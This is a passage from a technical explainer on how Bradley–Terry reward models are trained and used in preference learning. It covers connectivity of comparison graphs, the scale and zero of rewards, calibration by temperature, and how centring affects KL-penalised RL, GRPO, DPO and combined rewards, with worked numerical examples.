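A single line between two groups is as good as a thousand when data is unlimited, but not when it is limited, as the ten judgements of B and E showed. Fitting N separate scores takes N log N comparisons, a number that the survey by Fang and colleagues links to the shape of the graph. When every pair is equally likely to appear in the data, a random graph also becomes connected at about that number of comparisons.

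Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of connection that also works for networks. It depends on three things: how often each pair appears in the training data, P; which responses the model will have to rank later, Q; and the family H of reward functions that training can choose from. For two functions f and g in H, let D_P(f, g) be the average over training pairs of the squared difference between f's reward difference and g's. Let V_Q(f, g) be the variance of f − g across the test responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The connectivity is

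λ = the lowest value of D_P(f, g) / V_Q(f, g) over all f and g in H.

A low λ means that two reward functions could agree closely on the training pairs and still rank the test responses differently. If λ is zero, two such functions can be indistinguishable in training. A constant that depends only on the prompt cancels out of both D_P and V_Q, so a high λ is no evidence that rewards are comparable between prompts.

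When each response has its own score and the test treats all m responses equally, λ is m times the Fiedler value of the comparison graph. The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how often each pair appears, and it is zero exactly when the graph splits into separate groups. For the three responses about the sky, this gives the following.

| Share of comparisons: A–B, B–C, A–C | Connectivity λ |
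|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.99, 0.01, 0 | 0.045 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same lines, so the offset theorem gives the same result for both, but connectivity is 33 times lower in the third. For a linear head, λ is also an eigenvalue. It compares how much the response vectors differ in training pairs and in test pairs, along the direction in which the training pairs cover the test differences worst.

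The error bound of Pukdee and colleagues assumes that the true reward belongs to H, that judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that no reward in H exceeds B in size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error in the reward difference between two test responses is at most

(C/λ) · (1/c_B) · (R_n + M_B · √(log(2/δ)/n)).

Here n is the number of comparisons and C is a fixed constant. R_n measures how well functions in H can fit random noise on the training pairs, so it is larger for more flexible networks. The other two terms, c_B = σ(2B) · (1 − σ(2B)) and M_B = log(1 + exp(2B)), depend on the range of rewards.

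Halving the connectivity doubles the bound, and offsetting that takes about four times as many comparisons if R_n also shrinks like 1/√n. The range of rewards has a much larger effect. Raising B from 1 to 5 lowers c_B from 0.105 to 0.000045, because observing a nearly certain outcome gives little information about the exact size of the reward difference. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities affect the error than for predicting the error of a particular model.

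The model ranks two responses correctly whenever its error in estimating their reward difference is smaller than the true difference. Pukdee and colleagues use this to show that, for any positive k, accuracy is at least the share of test pairs whose true rewards differ by k or more, minus a penalty proportional to 1/(k²λ). Large true differences and high connectivity can both make ranking easier, but they may conflict. When annotators compare only excellent responses with terrible ones, the differences are large, but few comparisons connect the responses in between to any others.

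Some ways of collecting data push towards this extreme. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies pairs built by generating N responses and selecting the best. If the developer compares the best response with an independently drawn one, the graph approaches a star as N grows, with the best outcome at the centre. If the developer compares it with the worst of another sample, the graph shrinks to a single line. When each response has its own score and all responses are treated equally, a star with equally frequent lines has half the connectivity of a graph that joins every pair, and a single line has zero connectivity if there are more than two responses.

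### Connectivity in experiments and real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the measure on artificial data with 16 items and a known reward. They drew losing responses with probability proportional to exp(α · true reward) and adjusted the winners so that the true reward stayed the same. The losers are mostly poor when α is very negative and nearly as good as the winners when it is very positive. Connectivity was highest near the middle, at 3.97 for α = −0.5, and fell to 0.03 at α = −16 and 0.006 at α = 16. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This is expected of a worst-case measure, since the two functions that are hardest to tell apart may be unrelated to the true reward.

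Choosing the losing responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy when the true reward differences were large. It had little effect when the differences were small, because the judgements were then close to random.

To test this on real data, the researchers trained four linear heads on frozen vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from a different preference dataset. They then used all four heads to rank the same test pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instruction-following responses. They treated the rankings from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the correct answers. Since the test pairs were not independent draws of responses, they replaced the variance in the definition of λ with the average squared disagreement on the test pairs. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

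| Training dataset | Size of learned reward differences | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 0.0001) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy, even though their learned reward differences are larger than SHP's. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to a difference in subject matter, since both datasets emphasise safety. UltraFeedback has the highest accuracy despite lower connectivity than SHP, which they explain by its larger reward differences.

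Four datasets are too few to establish this explanation. PKU-SafeRLHF has a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly smaller reward differences, yet its accuracy is slightly higher. UltraFeedback also has an advantage because it comes from the same source as the test pairs. The datasets also differ in who made the judgements and how reliable those judgements are.

The connectivity values are very low. If training and test pairs had exactly the same distribution, λ would be 1, but for UltraFeedback against its own test set it is only 0.0009. This is probably because λ is determined by the worst of thousands of directions in the vector space, and 10,000 pairs may cover some of these directions poorly by chance. A more flexible network that includes all the linear heads can't have higher connectivity, because adding functions to H can't raise the minimum.

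## What the loss implies about the scale of the reward

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the comparison loss unchanged, but multiplying every reward by a constant changes it. In the sky example, the fitted rewards of 2.20, 1.10 and 0 give the favourite in each compared pair a 75 per cent chance of winning, and the average loss is 0.562. Doubling the rewards raises that chance to 90 per cent, which makes the two upsets much less probable and raises the loss to 0.655. Halving them lowers the chance to 63 per cent and also raises the loss, to 0.593.

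The unit of reward is one unit of log-odds. Because the predicted win probability p is σ(Δ), the reward difference Δ equals log(p/(1 − p)). A lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 per cent chance of winning. If A beats B in 80 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 4 to 1 and the fitted difference is log 4, or 1.386. If B has the same record against C, then A leads C by 2.773. The odds are now 16 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C 94.1 per cent of the time. (In the usual formula for chess ratings, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 rating points.)

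These figures are subject to sampling error. With 100 comparisons per pair, the difference of 1.386 has a standard error of 0.25, and the 95 per cent interval for the probability that A is preferred to C runs from about 89 to 97 per cent.

A reward implies a probability only when compared with another reward. A reward of 2 implies an 88 per cent chance of winning against a response with a reward of 0, but only an even chance against another response with a reward of 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a reward as the chance that a response is correct.

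### A unit borrowed from the noise

If the noise in annotators' judgments has spread s, the probability that one response beats another is σ(Δ/s), where Δ is the difference between their rewards. The fitted rewards are therefore the underlying rewards divided by s, as Sun and colleagues note. This doesn't change the ranking of responses, but it makes the unit of reward depend on the annotators.

Suppose that the true reward difference between A and B is 1.386. Careful annotators, with s = 1, choose A 80 per cent of the time. Careless annotators, with s = 2, choose A 67 per cent of the time, which gives a fitted difference of 0.693. A reward model fitted to the careless annotators' judgements would rank all responses the same way as one fitted to the careful annotators' judgements, but every reward difference would be half as large. We can't tell from the judgements which annotators are careless,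 because careless annotators who see large differences produce the same data as careful annotators who see small ones.

The noise can also vary within one pool. If people judge long proofs less reliably than short jokes, the same difference in quality will produce a smaller reward difference between two proofs than between two jokes.

Some kinds of carelessness distort the fitted rewards in a way that multiplying them all by one number would not undo. If annotators judge carefully four times in five and otherwise click at random, A's win rate drops from 80 to 74 per cent against B and from 94.1 to 85.3 per cent against C. In log-odds, A's lead over B shrinks by about a quarter, and its lead over C by more than a third. No response can win more than 90 per cent of the time, so no pair's log-odds can exceed 2.2.

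*Labels have Human Values* (2026) allows for different noise levels by dividing the reward difference by a temperature, a positive number learned separately for each group of annotators with similar values. But the rewards also depend on the group, so the judgements determine only the ratio of a group's rewards to its temperature. If all groups shared one reward function, their judgements would also determine how noisy each group is relative to the others, though not the overall scale of the rewards and temperatures.

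Another option is to check whether a conclusion depends on the unit. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* compared models of preference over a range of scaling factors, which have the same effect as a temperature. For people trained to compare clips by their total reward, the summed-reward model predicted their judgements best at every positive factor.

### When the best fit is infinite

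As s approaches zero, Δ/s grows without limit, so annotators who always choose the better response give no finite scale. The same problem can arise by chance in a small sample of noisy judgements. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford worked out exactly when it does. As Fang and colleagues explain, freely chosen scores have a finite best fit, unique up to an added constant, if and only if, however one splits the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other at least once.

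To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that one group has won every comparison with the other. Raising all the winning group's rewards by the same amount increases Δ for every judgement between the groups and leaves all other differences alone. The loss keeps falling, so no finite set of rewards is best. (If nobody has compared the groups at all, the loss stays the same instead, and the best fit is not unique.)

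Ford's condition is also sufficient for the loss to have a minimum at finite rewards. If the rewards change steadily in a direction that alters at least one reward difference, the responses can be split into those whose rewards increase fastest and all the others. By the condition, some response in the second group has beaten one in the first. Δ for that judgement falls without limit, so its loss grows without limit. The total loss therefore eventually rises in every such direction and, because it is convex, has a minimum at finite rewards.

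The eight judgements about the sky meet the condition, since A and B have each beaten the other, and so have B and C. If C had lost all four of its comparisons with B, it would have no wins, and the likelihood would keep rising as C's reward fell. A's predicted chance of beating B would still be 75 per cent, but the predicted chances of A and B beating C would approach 100 per cent. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan use graph theory to find which probabilities go to 0 or 1 in such cases and which remain well defined.

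Tournaments with many matches usually meet Ford's condition. Fang and colleagues report that it holds with high probability for a large, well-connected comparison graph. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) proves that a unique finite fit exists by ruling out any split in which one side won every match against the other. Reward datasets usually violate the condition, because annotators compare most responses only once, and a response that loses its only comparison has never beaten anything. If the scores can be chosen freely, the loss on such a pair falls to 0.0067 at Δ = 5 and 0.00005 at Δ = 10, but never reaches zero.

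A neural network's scores can't be set independently, but increasing their scale can still lower the loss. If the network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights of a linear score head doubles the positive reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses, which lowers the loss on every pair. For three pairs with reward differences of 0.5, 1 and 2, the average loss is 0.305. Doubling the rewards lowers it to 0.153, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 0.002. The rankings stay the same, and only the model's confidence changes.

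A linear head with 2,048 weights on a frozen backbone can rank any 2,048 pairs correctly, even if the labels are random, as long as the vectors h_win − h_lose are linearly independent. A larger trainable network can memorise many more pairs.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for annotators who also grade how much better the winner is. Their model learns thresholds that divide reward differences into grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". If the reward difference for every training pair falls in the right interval, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor moves each difference further from the boundaries of its interval and makes the recorded grade more probable. Learning the thresholds from data therefore does not determine the scale, so the researchers add regularisation, a penalty on large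 values.

### What keeps the scale finite

Conflicting labels are the only limit on the scale that comes from the judgements themselves. If we add a fourth pair to the three above, one that the model ranks wrongly with Δ = −1, doubling the rewards now raises the average loss from 0.557 to 0.646, and the best multiplier is about 0.96. Labels can also conflict across pairs with different responses. If annotators prefer the longer of two similar answers in one pair and the shorter in another, a network that can't tell the two cases apart must get one wrong.

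Whether conflicting labels limit the scale of the reward depends on the network. A small head on a frozen backbone may misrank many training pairs, as in the experiment by Rane and colleagues, where it ranked only about 60 per cent correctly. Scaling up such a model's rewards soon raises its loss. A large network trained for several epochs may instead memorise both conflicting labels, which then no longer limit the scale.

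Penalising large weights or rewards also ensures a finite fit. Fang and colleagues mention ridge regularisation, which penalises squared values and works whatever the outcomes of the comparisons. The strength of the penalty then determines the scale of the fitted rewards. For a single pair judged once, with freely chosen scores, the penalty added to the loss could be λ/2 times the sum of the two squared rewards, where λ is the penalty's strength.

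| Penalty strength λ | Fitted reward difference | Predicted chance that the winner wins again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 3.91 | 98% |

All three rows use the same single judgement. Weight decay acts on a network's weights instead of its rewards, so its effect is harder to calculate, but it also limits the scale by an amount the developer chooses. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. It adds a penalty that grows as a prediction approaches certainty, which keeps the best prediction for each pair below 1.

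Stopping early has a similar effect. If each score is a free parameter and the learning rate is small and fixed, the reward difference in a pair that has been judged once grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates. Training ten times longer adds about 2.3 to the difference, so the scale keeps growing, but more and more slowly. After the usual single epoch, the scale depends on the learning rate and the number of updates.

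In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model DeBERTa-v3-base on about 100,000 pairs for one epoch, using the plain comparison loss and three random seeds. On held-out pairs, the average size of the reward difference was 1.45, 1.57 and 1.46, while accuracy stayed between 74.3 and 74.9 per cent. Changing only the seed therefore changed the scale of the reward by up to 8 per cent.

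Softer labels changed the scale of the reward more. Lin and colleagues replaced the certain label for each pair with a target probability between one half and one, a more flexible version of label smoothing. Reward differences shrank by 10 per cent when each pair had its own target, by 17 per cent when all pairs in a group had the same target, and by 18 per cent when the researchers shuffled the individual targets within groups. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in all three cases, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice the change in scale.

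### Fitting a temperature

A developer can correct the scale after training by dividing every reward by a temperature T. The predicted win probability becomes σ(Δ/T), and the developer chooses the T that gives the lowest comparison loss on held-out judgements. A T above 1 means the model was overconfident, and a T below 1 means it was underconfident. Dividing by T does not change the order of the rewards, so the accuracy stays the same.

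Suppose a developer has 200 held-out comparisons. In half of them, the model scores one response 1 point higher than the other, and the higher-scored response wins 62 times. In the other half, the gap is 4 points, and the higher-scored response wins 88 times. The best temperature is almost exactly 2.

| Lead given by the model | Predicted wins before | Actual wins | Predicted wins with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
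| 1 | 73.1% | 62% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88% | 88.1% |

The average loss falls from 0.596 to 0.516, although the model still picks the winner in 75 per cent of pairs. Because T is a single number, fitting it takes far fewer comparisons than training the network did. With only 200 comparisons, a 95 per cent interval for T runs from about 1.6 to 2.8, and 2,000 would narrow it to between 1.8 and 2.2.

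The comparisons used to fit the temperature T must be new to the model. If the model ranks all its training pairs correctly, the loss on those pairs keeps falling as T approaches zero, so fitting T to them would make the overconfidence worse. It is also sensible to keep all the comparisons for one prompt on the same side of the split, as Lin and colleagues did. They fitted a temperature to each of their models on 11,026 pairs and tested it on 11,535 others. After this scaling, the models trained with the plain loss and its three softer-label versions had test losses between 0.513 and 0.515, so their original differences in scale, of up to 18 per cent, had almost no effect on how well they predicted judgements.

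Dividing the rewards by the temperature T puts them in a unit set by the held-out annotators' noise. If two reward models have temperatures fitted to the same held-out comparisons, their rescaled rewards are in comparable units, even if their training settings differed. How noisy those annotators are can't be inferred from the temperature, so the rewards of models calibrated on different pools of annotators may still be in different units.

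A single temperature also can't correct every kind of error. It works well in the table because the model was too confident by the same factor at both leads. If the responses with a lead of 4 had also won only 62 times, no T could have matched both results. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) notes this limit and warns that the method may fail if the held-out data do not resemble the data the model will be used on. This is a particular concern in reinforcement learning because a temperature fitted to the original model's responses may be wrong for the responses the policy writes later.

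*WildReward* (2026) uses Platt scaling, a slightly more flexible correction than a temperature, which predicts the preference probability p as σ(aΔ + b). It fits a and b on half of a benchmark and measures calibration on the other half. The drawback for pairwise comparisons is that when b is nonzero, swapping the two responses no longer turns p into 1 − p, as it does with a temperature.

### Recent measurements of calibration

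A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual win rates: for example, responses given a 70 per cent chance of winning win about 70 per cent of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean prediction and the actual win rate across bins of predictions, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it. In the example with 200 comparisons, the correction reduces this error from 0.107 to 0.002.

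Preference datasets usually list the winner first, which distorts measurements of calibration. The first response wins in 100 per cent of the records, so a correct prediction of 60 per cent looks 40 points too low. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting every pair in both orders. However, a model can have a low calibration error without being useful. If it gives every response the same reward, it predicts 50 per cent for every pair, and when each pair is counted in both orders, the first response wins exactly 50 per cent of the time.

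*RewardUQ* trained models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on three preference datasets, and their calibration errors on RewardBench were mostly below 0.10. Reward models in general probably do worse, because the researchers chose training settings that gave an error of at most 0.05 on validation data. The smaller models made many predictions near 50 per cent but were slightly overconfident in their more extreme ones. A combined score for accuracy and confidence improved less and less with model size, and the researchers suspect this is because larger models are more overconfident.

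*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four candidate responses. It used the Plackett–Luce formula to turn the four rewards into a probability that each response is the best. Models with lower calibration error also tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, so confidence is a weaker guide to correctness there. A temperature could correct only the part of their measured calibration error that comes from the scale of the rewards.

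Calibration errors from different papers are hard to compare because they can measure different things. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an error of 26.7 per cent on RewardBench for a 32-billion-parameter baseline, and 10.6 and 5.2 per cent for two versions of its own model. These figures measure how well the models sort single responses into bad, normal and good, not how well they predict the winner of a pair.

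Calibration on a benchmark with an agreed better response also differs from calibration to annotators. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer a response, a model calibrated to their judgements should give it a 60 per cent chance of winning. A benchmark that lists that response as correct counts it as winning every time, so the model will look underconfident on such pairs. Fitting a temperature to the benchmark would then raise the model's confidence above the rate at which annotators agree.

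## Setting the zero and the unit before the reward is used

The comparisons do not fix the zero of the reward, and its unit depends on the annotators' noise and the training settings, so a developer may want to change both after training. Whether either change matters depends on how the developer uses the reward.

### Choosing the zero

The simplest way to centre a reward is to subtract the average reward on a reference set from every reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its rewards so that the human-written summaries in its dataset averaged zero. The InstructGPT paper later did the same with example answers written by annotators. A positive reward is then supposed to mean that a response is better than a typical human-written one.

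This interpretation requires rewards to be comparable between prompts, but comparing responses within each prompt does not ensure that. In the earlier example of two prompts, one about the sky and one about the tides, the model happens to add 5 to every reward for the tides. The middle responses, B and E, will be the reference answers.

| Response | Raw reward | Minus the average of B and E | Minus the reference for the same prompt |
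|---|---|---|---|
| A (sky) | 2.20 | −1.20 | 1.10 |
| B (sky) | 1.10 | −2.30 | 0 |
| C (sky) | 0 | −3.40 | −1.10 |
| D (tides) | 6.39 | 2.99 | 0.69 |
| E (tides) | 5.69 | 2.30 | 0 |
| F (tides) | 5.00 | 1.60 | −0.69 |

Subtracting a single average doesn't remove the gap between the prompts, so A still looks worse than the reference answers. Subtracting the reward of each prompt's own reference answer removes the gap and gives the numbers an exact meaning. A's 1.10, for example, is the predicted log-odds that A beats B. But every prompt then needs a reference answer, and an error in that answer's reward affects every other reward for the prompt.

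A developer without reference answers can sample responses from a fixed policy and subtract their average reward. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of centring in a method that adds a bonus to the fitting of the reward. The bonus is larger for reward functions under which the best policy would have a higher average reward, which encourages the policy to try responses that might be good. Without centring, adding 5 to every reward would raise the policy's average reward by 5 and leave the comparison loss unchanged. A larger constant would always improve the objective, so the fit would have no optimum. Subtracting the fixed policy's average reward removes this problem, because the constant raises both averages equally.

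### Centring during training

The third method changes the loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add the term

η · (r_win + r_lose)²

for each pair, where η is a small positive number. Suppose that each response has its own score and appears in only one pair. The sum of the two rewards can then change without changing their difference Δ. The comparison loss depends only on Δ and the new term only on the sum, so the best fit keeps the same Δ and makes the sum zero. If A beats B 80 per cent of the time, rewards of 5 and 3.614 fit as well as 0.693 and −0.693 under the plain loss, but only the second pair minimises the new one. The term therefore selects one member of a family of equally good fits.

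The resulting zero lies halfway between the rewards of the two responses in the pair. It does not indicate how good the responses are, since a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones would each average zero.

The term can also shrink reward differences when a response appears in several pairs. In the sky example, annotators compare A with B and B with C. Both sums can be zero only if r_A = −r_B = r_C, but A should have a higher reward than C. By symmetry, the best fit has the form d, 0, −d, so both sums have size d. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

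σ(d) − 0.75 + 2ηd = 0.

| η | Reward difference d between A and B | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 64% |

A network may shrink reward differences even if each response appears only once, because the same weights affect both the sum and the difference of the two rewards in a pair. For instance, if annotators prefer longer answers, a pair of long answers will tend to have a high sum, and the term will push down the weight on length.

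Hugging Face leaves the term off by default in its training library TRL and recommends η = 0.01 to those who turn it on. EasyDeL, another library, has a default of 0.1 according to its *reward config*, although the example on the same page uses 0.01. In the sky example, η = 0.1 would cut the reward differences roughly in half. The effect is probably smaller in datasets where most responses appear once, but the size of the differences with and without the term is still worth checking.

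### The best policy under a KL penalty

The most common use of the reward, training a policy with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, does not depend on the zero at all. For one prompt, the policy π should maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over every possible response y. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of π from the reference model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

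To find the maximum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes these probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

Substituting this for r(y) in J makes the reference probabilities cancel and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

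Adding a constant c(x) to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the numerator of π* and Z by exp(c(x)/β), so the policy stays the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The constant can differ between prompts because the policy is a distribution over responses to a given prompt. Multiplying every reward by a number a changes the policy in the same way as dividing β by a, since r and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β.

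For two responses, Z cancels:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp(Δ/β).

Suppose the reward difference Δ between responses A and B is 1.386, which means that annotators choose A over B 80 per cent of the time. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by 4, so a policy that started at even odds gives A four times for every B, the same ratio as the annotators' choices. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds by 16, as it would if β stayed at 1 and the rewards were doubled.

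The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the reward. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, softer labels shrank reward differences by up to 18 per cent. That shrinkage would reduce the multiplier of 4 to about 3.1 unless the developer also lowered β from 1 to 0.82. Dividing rewards by a fitted temperature T has the same effect as multiplying β by T.

Some developers let the program adjust β until the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, set a target of 6 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when computed with natural logarithms). Doubling the rewards should then roughly double β and leave the final policy about the same.

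The choice of zero doesn't change the best policy, but it can make training noisier. Suppose a policy gives A and B equal probability and has one adjustable number, the log-odds of A against B. A basic update samples one response and multiplies its reward by the slope of its log-probability, which is 1/2 for A and −1/2 for B. If the rewards are 1 for A and −1 for B, the update is 0.5 for either response. Adding 5 to both rewards makes the update 3 for A and −2 for B. The average is still 0.5, but individual updates vary much more. Stiennon's team used PPO, which reduces this noise by subtracting an estimate of the expected reward. Centring the rewards therefore helps most while that estimate is still poor.

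### Best of n and rewards normalised within a group

Picking the best of n responses to a prompt depends only on how the reward ranks them, so neither the zero nor the unit matters. The number of samples, n, determines how far the choice moves from the original model. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound on the KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16 whatever the scale of the reward.

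Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) explicitly removes the reward's zero and unit. It samples several responses to each prompt, often 8 or 16 in the settings listed in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The sky rewards of 2.20, 1.10 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1 (with n − 1 in the standard deviation). Adding 5 to every reward or doubling them all beforehand gives the same values.

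This also discards useful information about how far apart the rewards are. The tides rewards also become 1, 0 and −1, although their differences are smaller, and rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would too. A group of responses with nearly equal rewards can therefore change the policy as much as a group with clear differences.

TRL can also divide the differences by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which preserves their relative sizes across prompts. But if that standard deviation is computed from raw rewards, the free constants matter again. For the six responses about the sky and the tides, it is 0.85 when the tides rewards have no added constant and 2.65 when the model adds 5 to them. The constant would make every normalised difference about a third as large, even though subtracting the group averages still removes it from the differences before they are divided.

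### How direct preference optimisation uses the cancellation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same formula but uses it in the opposite direction. Instead of finding the policy for a known reward, Rafailov and colleagues write the reward in terms of its best policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a real language model. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference:

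Δ = β · log(π(y_win|x)/π_ref(y_win|x)) − β · log(π(y_lose|x)/π_ref(y_lose|x)).

Putting this Δ into the comparison loss, −log σ(Δ), gives a loss that depends only on probabilities the two language models can compute. The developer trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage.

Suppose training raises A's probability from 0.010 to 0.020 and lowers B's from 0.010 to 0.005. With β = 1, Δ is log 2 − log 0.5, or 1.386, so the implied chance that annotators prefer A is 80 per cent. With β = 0.1, the same change in the policy gives a Δ of 0.139 and a chance of 53 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent would require multiplying the odds of A against B by 4^10, or about a million. A smaller β therefore allows the policy to move much further from the reference model to fit the same judgements.

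DPO also fixes the zero. Rafailov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, every family of rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt contains a member of the form β · log(π/π_ref). For that member, Z(x) is 1, because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. In the sky example, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives only A, B and C, each with probability 1/3, Z is (9 + 3 + 1)/3. Subtracting its logarithm, 1.47, changes the rewards from 2.20, 1.10 and 0 to 0.73, −0.37 and −1.47 and leaves the differences between them the same.

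DPO is equivalent to fitting a reward model first only if the policy is flexible enough to represent π* and the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, as *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains. The two methods can also differ when the best-fitting reward difference is infinite. If A wins its only comparison with B, the DPO loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. A separate reward model with a penalty on large rewards might stop at a difference of 2.13, as in the earlier example of a single judgement. Training a policy on that reward with β = 1 would multiply the reference policy's odds of A over B by only 8.4.

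### Thresholds and comparisons between prompts

A fixed threshold depends on both the zero and the unit. If a developer rejects every response with a reward below 1, A and B both pass on their raw sky rewards of 2.20 and 1.10. Centring the rewards on the average changes these to 1.10 and 0, so only A passes. Halving the raw rewards instead would also exclude B. A safer rule is to require a lead over a reference answer to the same prompt. A lead of 1.386 then means a predicted 80 per cent chance of beating that answer, provided the model is calibrated.

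Comparing rewards across prompts has a similar problem. Suppose a developer wants to keep the three best of the six responses in the first table for further training. If she ranks them by raw reward, she keeps D, E and F, even though F makes a false claim about the tides. Subtracting a single average from every reward doesn't change this. If she instead ranks them by reward relative to each prompt's own reference, A and D come first, and B and E tie for third.

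Comparing average rewards across different kinds of prompt can also mislead. Suppose a policy averages 2.0 on coding and 1.2 on poetry, while the reference answers average 1.9 and 0.4. The policy scores higher on coding, but it improves on the reference answers by only 0.1 there, compared with 0.8 on poetry. Comparing two policies on the same prompts with the same reward model is safer, because any constant added to a prompt's rewards shifts both averages equally. Haque and colleagues accordingly use one shared reward model when they compare policies built from different language models.

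### Combining several rewards

Developers sometimes train several reward models and combine their scores, so that one model's mistake has less influence. Suppose the first model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.2, while the second scores A at −0.6 and B at 0.4. The table shows how changing one model's zero or unit affects the average and the minimum.

| Change | Average for A | Average for B | Minimum for A | Minimum for B |
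|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Add 5 to the second model's rewards | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Triple the first model's rewards | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Adding 5 to the second model's rewards leaves B ahead on the average, because both averages rise by 2.5. But it reverses the ranking by minimum, because the minimum now comes from the first model for both responses. Eisenstein and colleagues needed their centring term because, as they point out, the minimum and the median are meaningless if each model has its own constant for a prompt. Tripling one model's rewards instead reverses the ranking by average, since that model now counts three times as much. Centring does not correct this, so the models also need a common unit, which can come from temperatures fitted to the same held-out comparisons.

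The unit also matters when a developer adds a learned reward to another kind of reward. The framework of Haque and colleagues combines a preference reward with a score for passing automatic checks. Suppose passing a check is worth 1 point, and response A passes while B fails, but B's preference reward is 1.386 higher, so B has the higher total. If noisier annotators had halved the preference rewards, B's would be only 0.693 higher and A would have the higher total. Passing the check would count for twice as much relative to the preference reward, without the developer intending it.

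Adding a constant to the preference reward can change which response has the higher total reward if some responses don't receive the preference reward. Suppose responses that fail a check get a total of zero, and the others get only their preference reward. A passing response with a preference reward of −1.1 then scores lower than a failing one, but adding 2 to the preference rewards would raise its score to 0.9 and reverse the order.

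The effect of clipping rewards to a fixed range also depends on the zero. Haque and colleagues limit rewards to between −3 and 3 in their experiments with small language models, because extreme values could lead a policy to write incoherent text. This limit would turn the raw tides rewards of 6.39, 5.69 and 5 all into 3, erasing their differences. Haque and colleagues avoid this by first whitening the rewards, that is, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.

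### Rewards at every step

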